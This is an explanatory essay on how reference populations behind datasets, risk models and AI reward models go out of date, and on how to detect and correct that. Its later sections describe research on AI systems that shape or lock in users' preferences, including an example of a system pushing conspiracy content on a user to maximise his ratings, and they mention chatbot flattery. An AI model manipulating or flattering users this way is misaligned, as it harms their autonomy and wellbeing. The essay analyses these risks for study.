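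OpenAI's usage data, by contrast, suggest that ChatGPT does not suit most newcomers badly. People who opened accounts from October 2025 onwards sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But OpenAI does not break this result down by age or language. It also leaves out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, so the result is weak evidence about people who gave up at once.

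Different groups also agree about a lot. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. The age of the raters hardly matters for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula. People disagree more about values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of an assistant reflecting their own values at only 54 on average, and their answers varied widely.

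An assistant can also work out some of what a user wants from the request itself. InstructGPT could follow non-English instructions despite having very few in its training data, though it often replied in English. When Zhang and colleagues tested models in Hindi, some gave more traditional answers. Describing the user explicitly has helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of particular groups, and most models improved slightly for nearly every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Elle found no evidence that such prompts could remove the biases of reward models.

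Finally, developers can update their preference data, and the InstructGPT researchers described collecting new comparisons as their models improved. By January 2024, ChatGPT users in 193 countries could send OpenAI feedback on the answers they received, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), a far wider pool than 40 contractors. But people who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and they still see only the current model's answers.

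## How to detect and correct an outdated reference population

New feedback from users does not show a developer what to repair. The users may be different people, the right answer for a given person may have changed, or a label may have a new meaning. Developers have four main checks, and each can miss at least one of these changes:

| Check | What it needs | Different people | Different right answers | New meaning of a label |
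|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | New measurements | Only people outside the old range | No | No |
| Old-or-new classifier | New cases | Yes | Only with new answers | Only with new answers |
| Calibration by group and year | New cases with answers | Only if it causes errors | Yes | Yes, but looks like different right answers |
| Provenance record | Documents | Suggests where to look | No | Yes, if it dates each definition |

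### Coverage audits

An auditor starts by writing down which people the specification covers. For a size table, this is a range of measurements. For a learned model, it could be every combination of age band and language with at least 50 old records. The auditor then draws a random sample of current users, measures them the way the original surveyors did, and counts how many the specification doesn't cover.

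If 60 of 400 users fall outside, the share is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points. But if 40 of the 400 are over 65, and 20 of those fall outside, the share for older users is 50%, with a margin of more than 15 points. The auditor should decide in advance which groups matter and sample enough of each. The Los Alamos team did not do this when it checked its military data on 200 men.

A coverage audit cannot detect a change in the proportions of people who were already in the records. Groups A and B, the raters who disagreed about short and long answers, were both in the old preference data, so coverage would have been 100% before and after group B grew from 20% to 60% of users.

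*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020), a guide to machine-learning projects by Mercedes-Benz engineers and academic colleagues, describes a simpler check that many teams already run. The team lists the plausible values for each column, compares incoming data with them, and sets aside records that fall outside them. This catches broken sensors and typing errors, but if the limits come from the old population, it also removes the people whom the old records left out. Studer and colleagues advise making the limits wide enough for every value that could occur, but then the check will not detect a change of population.

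### Telling old records from new ones

A classifier can find differences between old and new records that nobody thought to look for. The developer combines equal numbers of each and deletes the dates and anything else that reveals them, such as a new file format. The developer then trains the classifier on half the records to guess which are new, and tests it on the other half. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference. If it does better, the developer can look for the difference in the columns it relies on.

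In the invented clinic described earlier, 60% of the old patients coughed and 70% of the new ones do. The best rule is to guess "new" for every patient with a cough, which is right for 70% of the new patients and 40% of the old ones, or 55% overall. On 2,000 test records the margin of error is about 2 points, so the difference is real. But the score would be 55% whether the clinic had started admitting more people with coughs or there had been an outbreak.

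Very large files cause the opposite problem. With a million test records, a score of 50.2% is statistically significant, but the difference may be too small to matter.

The result also depends on which columns the classifier receives. If groups A and B send the same requests, a classifier that receives only the requests will score 50%. If it also receives the raters' choices, it can score 60%, because 60% of the old choices and only 40% of the new ones favour short answers. With the raters' group, it can reach 70%.

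### Calibration by group and year

Once the developer has answers for new cases, the most useful check is to compare predictions with results separately for each group and each period. For the two groups of raters, the comparison looks like this:

| Share preferring the short answer | Old records | Current users |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's prediction | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% |
| Group A | 70% | 70% |
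| Group B | 20% | 20% |

The overall figure fell by 20 points while neither group's own figure changed, so the cause must be a change in the mixture of the two groups. If group A's own figure had fallen, its members' preferences might have changed, or someone might have reworded the question. The table also shows that the reward model's predictions for both groups were wrong from the start, although its overall prediction was exactly right.

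Small groups make this check unreliable. If a group has had 50 heart attacks, chance alone can move the count by about 14 either way, so a score could be 20% too high for that group and nobody could tell. The outcomes may also not be known for years, and people may have acted on the predictions in the meantime.

Preference data is quick to check because the developer can show current users a few hundred of the old comparisons and see how they choose. The responses and the wording are the same, so any difference larger than chance must come from the people or from the passage of time. Asking the original raters again helps to separate these causes. If they choose as they did before and current users do not, the difference comes from who the raters were rather than from a change over time. The check works less well when the old responses came from a much weaker model, since current users may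 dislike all of them.

### Provenance records

A provenance record states who was in the sample, who was left out, how the surveyors found people, when they took the measurements, how they defined each measurement, and why they collected the data. The date of measurement matters more than the date of publication, as the dress-size tables show. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose adding questions about representativeness to the documents that accompany datasets.

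*Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (Vera-Jaramillo, 2026), which estimates monthly employment for 33 territories back to 1993, is unusually thorough in marking where its figures come from. A figure is "observed" if the statistics office published it for that place and period, "anchored" if it is an estimate that has to agree with an official figure, "reconstructed" if a fixed rule derives it from another place or an older survey, and "modeled" if it comes from a statistical model with no official figure to constrain it. A researcher can drop all the modeled figures and see whether a conclusion still holds.

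Notes on who is missing from the data can also explain discrepancies. Between 2007 and 2013, the population figures for Colombia's territories added up to about 2.8% more people than the labour survey's national total. The survey did not cover nine territories, which had about 2.8% of the population. An analyst who didn't know this could have attributed the gap to error.

A provenance record is the best protection against a change in what a label means. Colombia's statistics office, for example, changed its definition of informal work in 2021, and a reader could not tell this from the numbers alone. The record is also the only one of the four checks that can show when someone is using data for a purpose its makers did not intend. But even a complete record cannot show whether people have changed since the data was collected.

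### Reweighting the old records

If only the mixture of people has changed, the developer may be able to keep the old records and count some of them more than others. The weight for each group is

weight = share of the served population ÷ share of the reference population

Group A fell from 80% to 40%, so its weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Group B rose from 20% to 60%, so its weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3. With 1,000 old comparisons, 800 of them from group A, the weighted preference for short answers is

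(800 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 200 × 3 × 0.2) / (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3) = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40

This is the correct figure for current users. If the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight and retrains the reward model, without collecting new ratings, the reward difference changes from +0.405 to −0.405 and the long answer ranks first.

The cost is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. Statisticians estimate this cost with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry about the same information:

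n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500

The formula is a rule of thumb, but it is close here. Calculated directly, the reweighted figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, the same as a new sample of about 545 people with the right proportions. The effective sample size falls much further if a group was rare in the original sample. If group B had supplied only 10 of the 1,000 comparisons, each of those 10 would need a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28.

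Developers who do not know which groups matter can get weights from the old-or-new classifier. Among equal numbers of old and new patients at the clinic, 700 of every 1,300 who cough are new. The weight for a coughing patient is the number of new ones divided by the number of old ones, 700/600, or about 1.17. Multiplying the 400 old patients who were sick and coughing by this weight gives an estimate of 467 such patients among the new ones. This is right if the clinic has admitted more people with coughs, but in an outbreak the true number is 600, so the weights would be wrong.

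Weighting by several characteristics at once soon leaves too few people in each group. Two sexes, six age bands, five ethnic groups and ten languages make 600 combinations, so 1,000 records would average fewer than two per combination. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that, for this reason, a project to balance the people in ImageNet's photographs could adjust only one characteristic at a time.

A common compromise is to match each characteristic's totals in turn. The developer scales the weights so that each sex has the right share, then so that each age band does. The second adjustment slightly changes the shares of the sexes, so the developer repeats both until all the shares are right. Even then, a combination such as older women can have the wrong share.

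### What weights cannot repair

If a group supplied no old records, its reference share is zero and it has no weight. For example, if a new group C makes up 10% of users and groups A and B make up 36% and 54%, the reweighted old data still give 0.40, which amounts to assuming that group C has the same preferences as everyone else.

The developer can at least work out how much this assumption matters. Groups A and B together contribute 0.36 × 0.7 + 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.36. Group C can add anything from 0 to 0.10, so the true figure is between 0.36 and 0.46. That is below 0.5, so long answers win whatever group C prefers. If group C made up 30% of users, the range would be 0.28 to 0.58, which includes 0.5, and the developer would have to ask group C's members.

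Estimating a missing group from similar ones is possible but hard to check. Vera-Jaramillo tested the Colombian method by treating territories with official figures as if they had none, and its estimates of labour rates were off by 2.2 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for similar territories, but the ones without survey coverage are mostly in the Amazon and Orinoco regions and could easily be less typical. Vera-Jaramillo acknowledges that nobody can measure the accuracy there.

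Weights also fail when judgements have changed within a group. If group A's preference for short answers had dropped from 70% to 50%, the figure for current users would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, but the reweighted records would still give 0.40. The developer could get 0.32 by, for example, giving more weight to members of group A who chose long answers, but would need to know the new preferences already to choose the right weights.

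### Collecting new data and pooling it with old

These are the results of several remedies for the original two-group example, in which the true figure is 40%. The new samples contain both groups in the right proportions.

| Comparisons used | Estimated preference for short answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old | 60% | ±3 points |
| 1,000 old, reweighted | 40% | ±4 points |
| 1,000 old and 100 new | 58% | ±3 points |
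| 100 new | 40% | ±8 points |
| 1,000 new | 40% | ±3 points |

Only a new survey can address all three kinds of change. It should be *stratified*, meaning that surveyors divide the population into groups and sample each one separately. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite work showing that this gives steadier estimates than sampling at random from the whole population, especially when the groups are very different. Surveyors can also recruit extra people from small groups and then weight their data to match each group's true share of the population, as NIOSH did with respirator users.

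New surveys are expensive. To estimate one preference to within 5 percentage points in each of ten groups, a developer needs about 384 people per group, or 3,840 in all. An assistant handles many kinds of requests, so the developer would have to measure many preferences.

Pooling old and new data is cheaper, but the old records can easily outweigh the new ones. In the table, adding 100 new comparisons to 1,000 old ones moves the estimate only from 60% to 58%, and the developer would do better to use only the new ones. If the old figure had been wrong by only 2 points, it would have been more accurate than an estimate from the 100 new comparisons, which is typically off by about 4 points. Pooling therefore suits small changes. It worked for the body scans of CAESAR and SizeUSA, which were only a few years apart. Hatherley cites research in which adding data lowered a model's overall accuracy,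 or its accuracy for the group it served worst.

### Adjusting the output

*Recalibration* corrects the model's percentages without changing its ranking. If S, the baseline figure in the old heart-risk equation for white men, were now 0.95 instead of 0.9144, updating it would lower the predicted risk of the 55-year-old in the earlier example from 5.3% to 3.1%. A hospital that had recorded 100 events could estimate the overall correction to within about 20%, but it would need far more data to build a new model.

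Recalibration cannot correct a wrong ranking. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. That only changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the assistant would move more or less strongly towards the same answers.

Moving the cut-off is even easier. If every predicted risk is double the true one, treating patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% selects the same people as treating those with a true risk of at least 5%. But if the predictions are double for men and correct for women, a single cut-off of 10% means a true risk of 5% for men and 10% for women. The new American cut-offs for statins had a similar limitation, since they restored much of the total number of patients but did not select the same patients.

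### Fitting the individual

Some products avoid much of the problem by adapting to each person. A driver can move a car seat, and an employer can test a respirator on the worker who will wear it. Similarly, an assistant can learn from a user's earlier choices.

In the two-group example, always giving the long answer suits current users 60% of the time. If the assistant has seen one choice by each user and gives answers of the length that user chose, the figure rises to 64%. After three choices, it reaches 69%. Even an assistant that knew everyone's group would reach only 76%, because people within a group do not always agree.

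These gains still depend on the old population, because the assistant interprets a user's choices using what the old raters in groups A and B preferred. A member of an unrecorded group C would get answers meant for whichever group they resembled. New users also get the default until they have made some choices.

Evidence from real assistants is less encouraging. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling language models which group a user belonged to only slightly improved their match with opinion polls, although that test used group labels rather than the user's own choices.

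### The costs of updating

A new reference population breaks the comparison with earlier results. If a hospital replaces its risk model and the number of high-risk patients falls by a fifth, the patients may be healthier or the model may be different. The usual solution is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Vera-Jaramillo joins Colombia's older labour survey to its successor by multiplying the older figures by the average ratio of new to old figures where the surveys overlap. If the new survey gives 110 where the old one gives 100, an old figure of 80 becomes 88. This preserves the trend but assumes that the ratio was the same in the earlier years.

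After an update, the people who rely on a system also have to relearn it. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases in which experts cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The doctor may accept the second diagnosis merely because it is newer, though it is not necessarily right. If two hospitals update their copies separately to suit their local patients, a doctor who works at both can face the same problem.

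Hatherley argues mostly from imagined cases like these, but also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates to a model sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with it. The participants' performance recovered once they learned when to trust the new version.

One remedy is to measure an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 850, including 720 of the original 800. Compatibility is then 720/800, or 90%. The new model is more accurate overall, but it makes 80 mistakes on cases where users had good reason to trust the old one. Developers can train for higher compatibility, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

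Compatibility is a bad goal when the old specification was wrong. The old reward model matched the 40% of current users' choices that favoured short answers, while the corrected one matches the 60% that favoured long answers. These choices don't overlap, so the models' compatibility is zero, and a rule requiring any compatibility above zero would have blocked the correction.

Hatherley also considers "update cards", short notes for users on changes in accuracy and in the people represented in the training data. These would be hard to maintain for a model that changes every other day, and they describe the model in general without explaining a particular diagnosis. They seem more useful than these limits suggest when the reference population changes, since a doctor who learns that a model now has data on older patients knows to expect different results for them.

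### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score borrowers or job applicants. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and the data must take account of the place and setting where it will be used. Developers must also address where the data came from, what they assume the data represent, and what is missing.

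These duties would require developers to state an assumption about the population that they might otherwise leave unstated. However, the article sets no maximum age for data, and its list of relevant settings covers geography and behaviour but not time. "Sufficiently" also has no agreed numerical meaning. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

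The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the data rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore keep selling a system with an old reference population, and might hesitate to retrain it in case that counted as a significant change.

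The same regulation allows developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. This makes it easier to audit a model by group. However, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so a developer repeating the audit five years later might have to collect it again.

American rules on medical AI focus on making updates easier. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan along with a new device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*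 (2025) that some changes will still need a new application.

A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a model on new patients every two years, but it would have to foresee the need. The guidance is also not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, quoting the agency. The FDA may issue more guidance. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

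### A procedure for inherited data

A team that takes over an old dataset or reward model could proceed as follows:

1. Save an unaltered copy of the data and the model, and record every later change. Studer and colleagues recommend this kind of version control so that a team can trace and undo its mistakes.
2. Describe the current users in numbers, including groups that the system was not designed for.
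3. Trace the people behind each part separately: the labels, the cut-offs, the test set and, for a reward model, the language model it started from. Write "unknown" where the trail ends.
4. Collect a few hundred recent cases, with enough from each important group. Get answers from current users or from actual outcomes, and keep the old panel out of it.
5. Train the old-or-new classifier, first without the answers and then with them, and compare predictions with answers in each group.
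6. Choose the cheapest remedy that fits the change. Reweight if only the proportions have changed and the effective sample size is still adequate. Recalibrate if the ranking holds but the percentages are wrong. If people's judgements have changed or a group is missing, collect new data.
7. Test the result on recent cases that played no part in the repair. Run both versions together for a time, and tell users which people's results are likely to change.
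8. Decide what will trigger the next check, such as a shift of 10 percentage points in any group's share of users. A date alone is not enough, since ASTM's eight-year rule led to new editions without necessarily leading to new measurements.

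## When an old reference population is kept on purpose

American children were heavier in 1988–1994 than in earlier decades. A doctor who compares a heavy child with other children of the same period may see nothing unusual and miss a health problem. This can be a good reason to keep an old reference population even though the served population has changed.

A reference population can be used for a *descriptive reference*, which records how a group of people are, or a *prescriptive standard*, which sets out how people should be. Kuczmarski, Ogden and Guo (2002) draw this distinction for children's growth charts in *2000 CDC Growth Charts for the United States* and acknowledge that people often use a reference as if it were a standard.

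### American growth charts

A growth chart shows the spread of heights or weights at each age as a set of curves called percentiles. A five-year-old girl on the 25th percentile for weight weighs at least as much as 25% of the five-year-old girls in the reference population. Doctors have long used the 5th and 95th percentiles as warning lines.

In 1977 the National Center for Health Statistics issued new growth charts for the United States. For older children it used national surveys, but none of these had measured babies under one. To avoid mixing very different sources, it based the charts for birth to age three entirely on a study by the Fels Research Institute in Yellow Springs, Ohio. The institute had measured white, middle-class babies, most of them formula-fed, between 1929 and 1975.

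Feeding matters because breastfed babies tend to gain weight faster than formula-fed babies in the first two or three months but weigh less from six to twelve months, so a healthy breastfed baby could seem to be falling behind on the 1977 charts. The charts used the Ohio babies because their measurements were available, not because anyone had chosen them as a model of healthy growth.

In 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised the charts and replaced almost all the Ohio data with national data. For babies 50 to 70 cm long, the new 5th percentile of weight was about the same as the old 25th, so the new charts classify more babies as underweight.

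The CDC's latest survey at the time, from 1988–1994, had weighed children of all ages, but Kuczmarski and colleagues deliberately excluded the weights of those aged six and over. Including them would have raised the upper curves, so doctors would have identified fewer children as overweight. The team consulted numerous experts and accepted that the exclusion meant "straying from a pure reference".

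Suppose weights follow a bell curve and the average rises by 0.4 standard deviations. The share of children above the old 95th percentile then rises from 5% to about 11%. A chart redrawn from the new weights would bring the share back to 5%, however heavy children became.

The exclusion makes the charts harder to interpret. CDC kept the heights of the children whose weights it excluded, so a ten-year-old's height chart draws on surveys from 1963 to 1994 and the weight chart only on surveys up to 1980. A parent who hears that a child is on the 95th percentile for weight may well think that 5% of today's children are heavier. The exclusion also stops the cut-off from rising, but it doesn't show that children's weights in 1963–1980 were the healthiest.

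### A chart of how children should grow

In the late 1970s the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the American charts worldwide, although the data did not meet all of WHO's criteria. A review in the 1990s found that healthy breastfed babies from well-off families in Europe and North America did not follow the curves, and neither did healthy breastfed babies from Chile, Egypt, Hungary, Kenya and Thailand. The reviewers asked for a standard instead of another reference.

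In *WHO Child Growth Standards based on length/height, weight and age*, the WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study Group (2006) explains how it built its reference population. Between 1997 and 2003, the group measured children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. It looked for families whose circumstances would not hold back a child's growth and mothers who did not smoke. For babies followed from birth, mothers also had to be willing to breastfeed exclusively or mainly for at least four months and to continue breastfeeding for at least a year.

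| | Followed from birth to age two | Measured at 18–71 months |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 13,741 | 21,510 |
| Left out at screening | about 83% | 69% |
| Final sample | 1,737 | 6,669 |

Only 882 of the babies followed from birth met every condition for the full two years, about 6% of those screened. The rest of that group contributed only their measurements at birth. Such a sample would describe children in the six countries very poorly, but the exclusions are intentional for a standard, so a critic has to dispute the conditions rather than the sample's representativeness.

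The study group also decided which measurements to keep. Many weights were high even among children chosen for their good circumstances, so the study group removed older children's weights that were more than two standard deviations above the median for their height. It kept small babies born at full term because it considered them normal in well-off populations.

WHO states that the standards can be used for children everywhere, regardless of ethnicity, wealth or feeding. The best evidence is that differences between the six sites accounted for only about 3% of the variation in children's length, compared with 70% for differences between individuals at the same site. This strongly supports using a single length chart, but the figure does not cover weight. WHO also describes all 8,440 children in the study as breastfed, which is a loose description of the older group, who needed only three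 months of any breastfeeding to qualify.

CDC sees little advantage in WHO's body mass index charts for children aged two to five because it says both organisations measured most children once and selected them similarly. The claim about selection is hard to accept, since WHO's researchers excluded 69% of the older children they screened, while CDC used surveys designed to represent the whole country.

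A standard also goes out of date for different reasons than a reference does. If babies became heavier next year, WHO's charts would still show what WHO considers healthy growth. But the charts might need replacing if doctors changed their advice on feeding, even if babies stayed the same size.

### Which preferences should an assistant learn?

AI researchers have a similar dispute about preference data. Some hold that an assistant should learn what people prefer now, because the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Researchers who favor current preferences would have the assistant place the order, because refusing would let Alice's earlier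 preference override what she wants now.

Others reply that people often want things they would reject if they knew more or thought longer, so an assistant should learn what they would endorse on reflection. The best-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Carroll and colleagues object that someone must then make a moral choice about which preferences are correct. The approach is also hard to put into practice because no one can recruit a panel of people who have finished reflecting, whereas WHO's researchers could find and weigh children raised in the recommended conditions.

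A third group wants AI to learn how values change over time, because an assistant trained on one period's preferences will learn that period's moral blind spots and may reinforce them in its users. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite the abolition of slavery as a case in which society's values improved.

To test ways of doing this, they trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century, two for each century, to stand in for the people of the time. One test checks whether an AI can keep up with changing values, and another whether it can anticipate them. In a third, the AI's answers also influence the stand-ins.

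Predicting values had no clear advantage over following them. When the researchers trained directly on preferences, following each century's values scored 31.7 on the anticipation test, and the best method of extending the trend scored 31.3. With a separate reward model, the scores were 23.3 and 29.5. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

The stand-ins are also doubtful. All of them started as Llama 3, a model that had already learned from modern text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the historical texts are in English. The researchers say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but their anticipation test gives more credit for matching later centuries, which in effect assumes that later values are better. Children's weights show the danger of that assumption, because extending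 their trend would have produced a chart on which even more heavy children looked normal.

### Can feedback freeze people's views?

Learning from current preferences might also prevent those preferences from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an assistant learns a view from its users and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the assistant learns from these more confident users.

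In their mathematical model, one AI talks with N − 1 users. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's stated confidence, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, recycled confidence grows until new evidence can no longer correct it, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights of 0.09 give 0.81, so the recycled confidence fades, while weights of 0.11 give 1.21, so the group becomes stuck in its false belief.

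Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, but that depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence as if each user were a separate source of evidence. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model that repeatedly consulted another copy as an expert. On all four topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, who differ from each other more than copies of one model do and can learn from other sources.

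One study analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year to measure how varied real users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among those of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates.

A change in who was using the site could have the same effect, so Qiu and colleagues compared messages from the same heavy users before and after updates. Variety still fell on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They call their evidence early-stage, which seems right.

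### When the system changes its users

Carroll and colleagues describe a more direct problem. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. He would rate the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. After three, his total would be +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives over time will show him conspiracy theories from the start.

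A developer who then surveyed Bob would find that he sincerely wanted more of them. The survey would be recent, its sample would match the served population, and the system's predictions could be perfectly calibrated. Updating to current users is therefore unsafe when the system has helped shape them. The Air Force's database of female aircrew had a milder form of this fault, because the old height rule had influenced who was in it but had not changed anyone's height.

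Keeping Bob's original preferences is not safe either. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer first asked him, the system would keep him that way even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each:

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It pays to make the user easier to please |
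| The user's at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the user ends up satisfied |
| The user's at the start | The user may be held to views or ambitions they have given up |
| Those the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help the user develop better ones |
| The user's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | The system may be able to do very little |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Clickbait scores well and damages trust later |
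| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the user's possible preferences, with none worse served than if the system did nothing | Often, doing nothing is the only option left |

The examples are invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues do point to real behaviour that fits the pattern, such as flattery by chatbots.

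A developer could measure a system's influence by giving it to randomly chosen people and comparing their preferences with those of people who did not get it. The experiment could not determine whether any change was bad, because good influences, such as a good music teacher, also change what people like.

### A reason, an owner and a review date

One proposal is to count an old reference population as justified, rather than neglected, only if it has a stated reason, a named owner and a review date. This test works fairly well on the cases so far. ASTM's misses' dress sizes had an owner and an eight-year deadline, but the committee gave no reason for still using women of 1940 as the starting point. CDC clearly owned its charts and had a good reason for leaving out recent weights. It promised to keep evaluating the charts but set no review date.

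The 1977 infant charts used Ohio babies as a stopgap reference population. A national survey of 1976–1980 included babies from six months of age, and the next one included them from two months, yet the charts stayed in use until 2000. It would have helped to write down when the Ohio data should be replaced, for example "once a national survey covers infants", and to check regularly whether that had happened.

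A bad reference population could still pass if an AI company wrote that its raters of 2022 had sound values, put a manager in charge and renewed the decision every year. Evidence must also be able to overturn the reason for keeping the population. Doctors can follow children for years to find out whether the heavier ones become ill more often. But a company that believes its old raters had better values can treat every disagreement from new users as a sign that the new users are wrong.

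The owner may also have an interest in the answer. Carroll and colleagues note that companies' incentives often conflict with their users' well-being. A company that profits from frequent use has little reason to ask whether its assistant has made people want to use it more. Reviewers from outside the company would help, particularly if some had hardly used the assistant, but their values would still be those of one group at one time.

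A developer can update the reference population for some of an assistant's behaviors and keep the old one for others. For example, it could adjust the usual answer length every few months to suit current users, but keep a rule against flattery even if users came to enjoy flattery.
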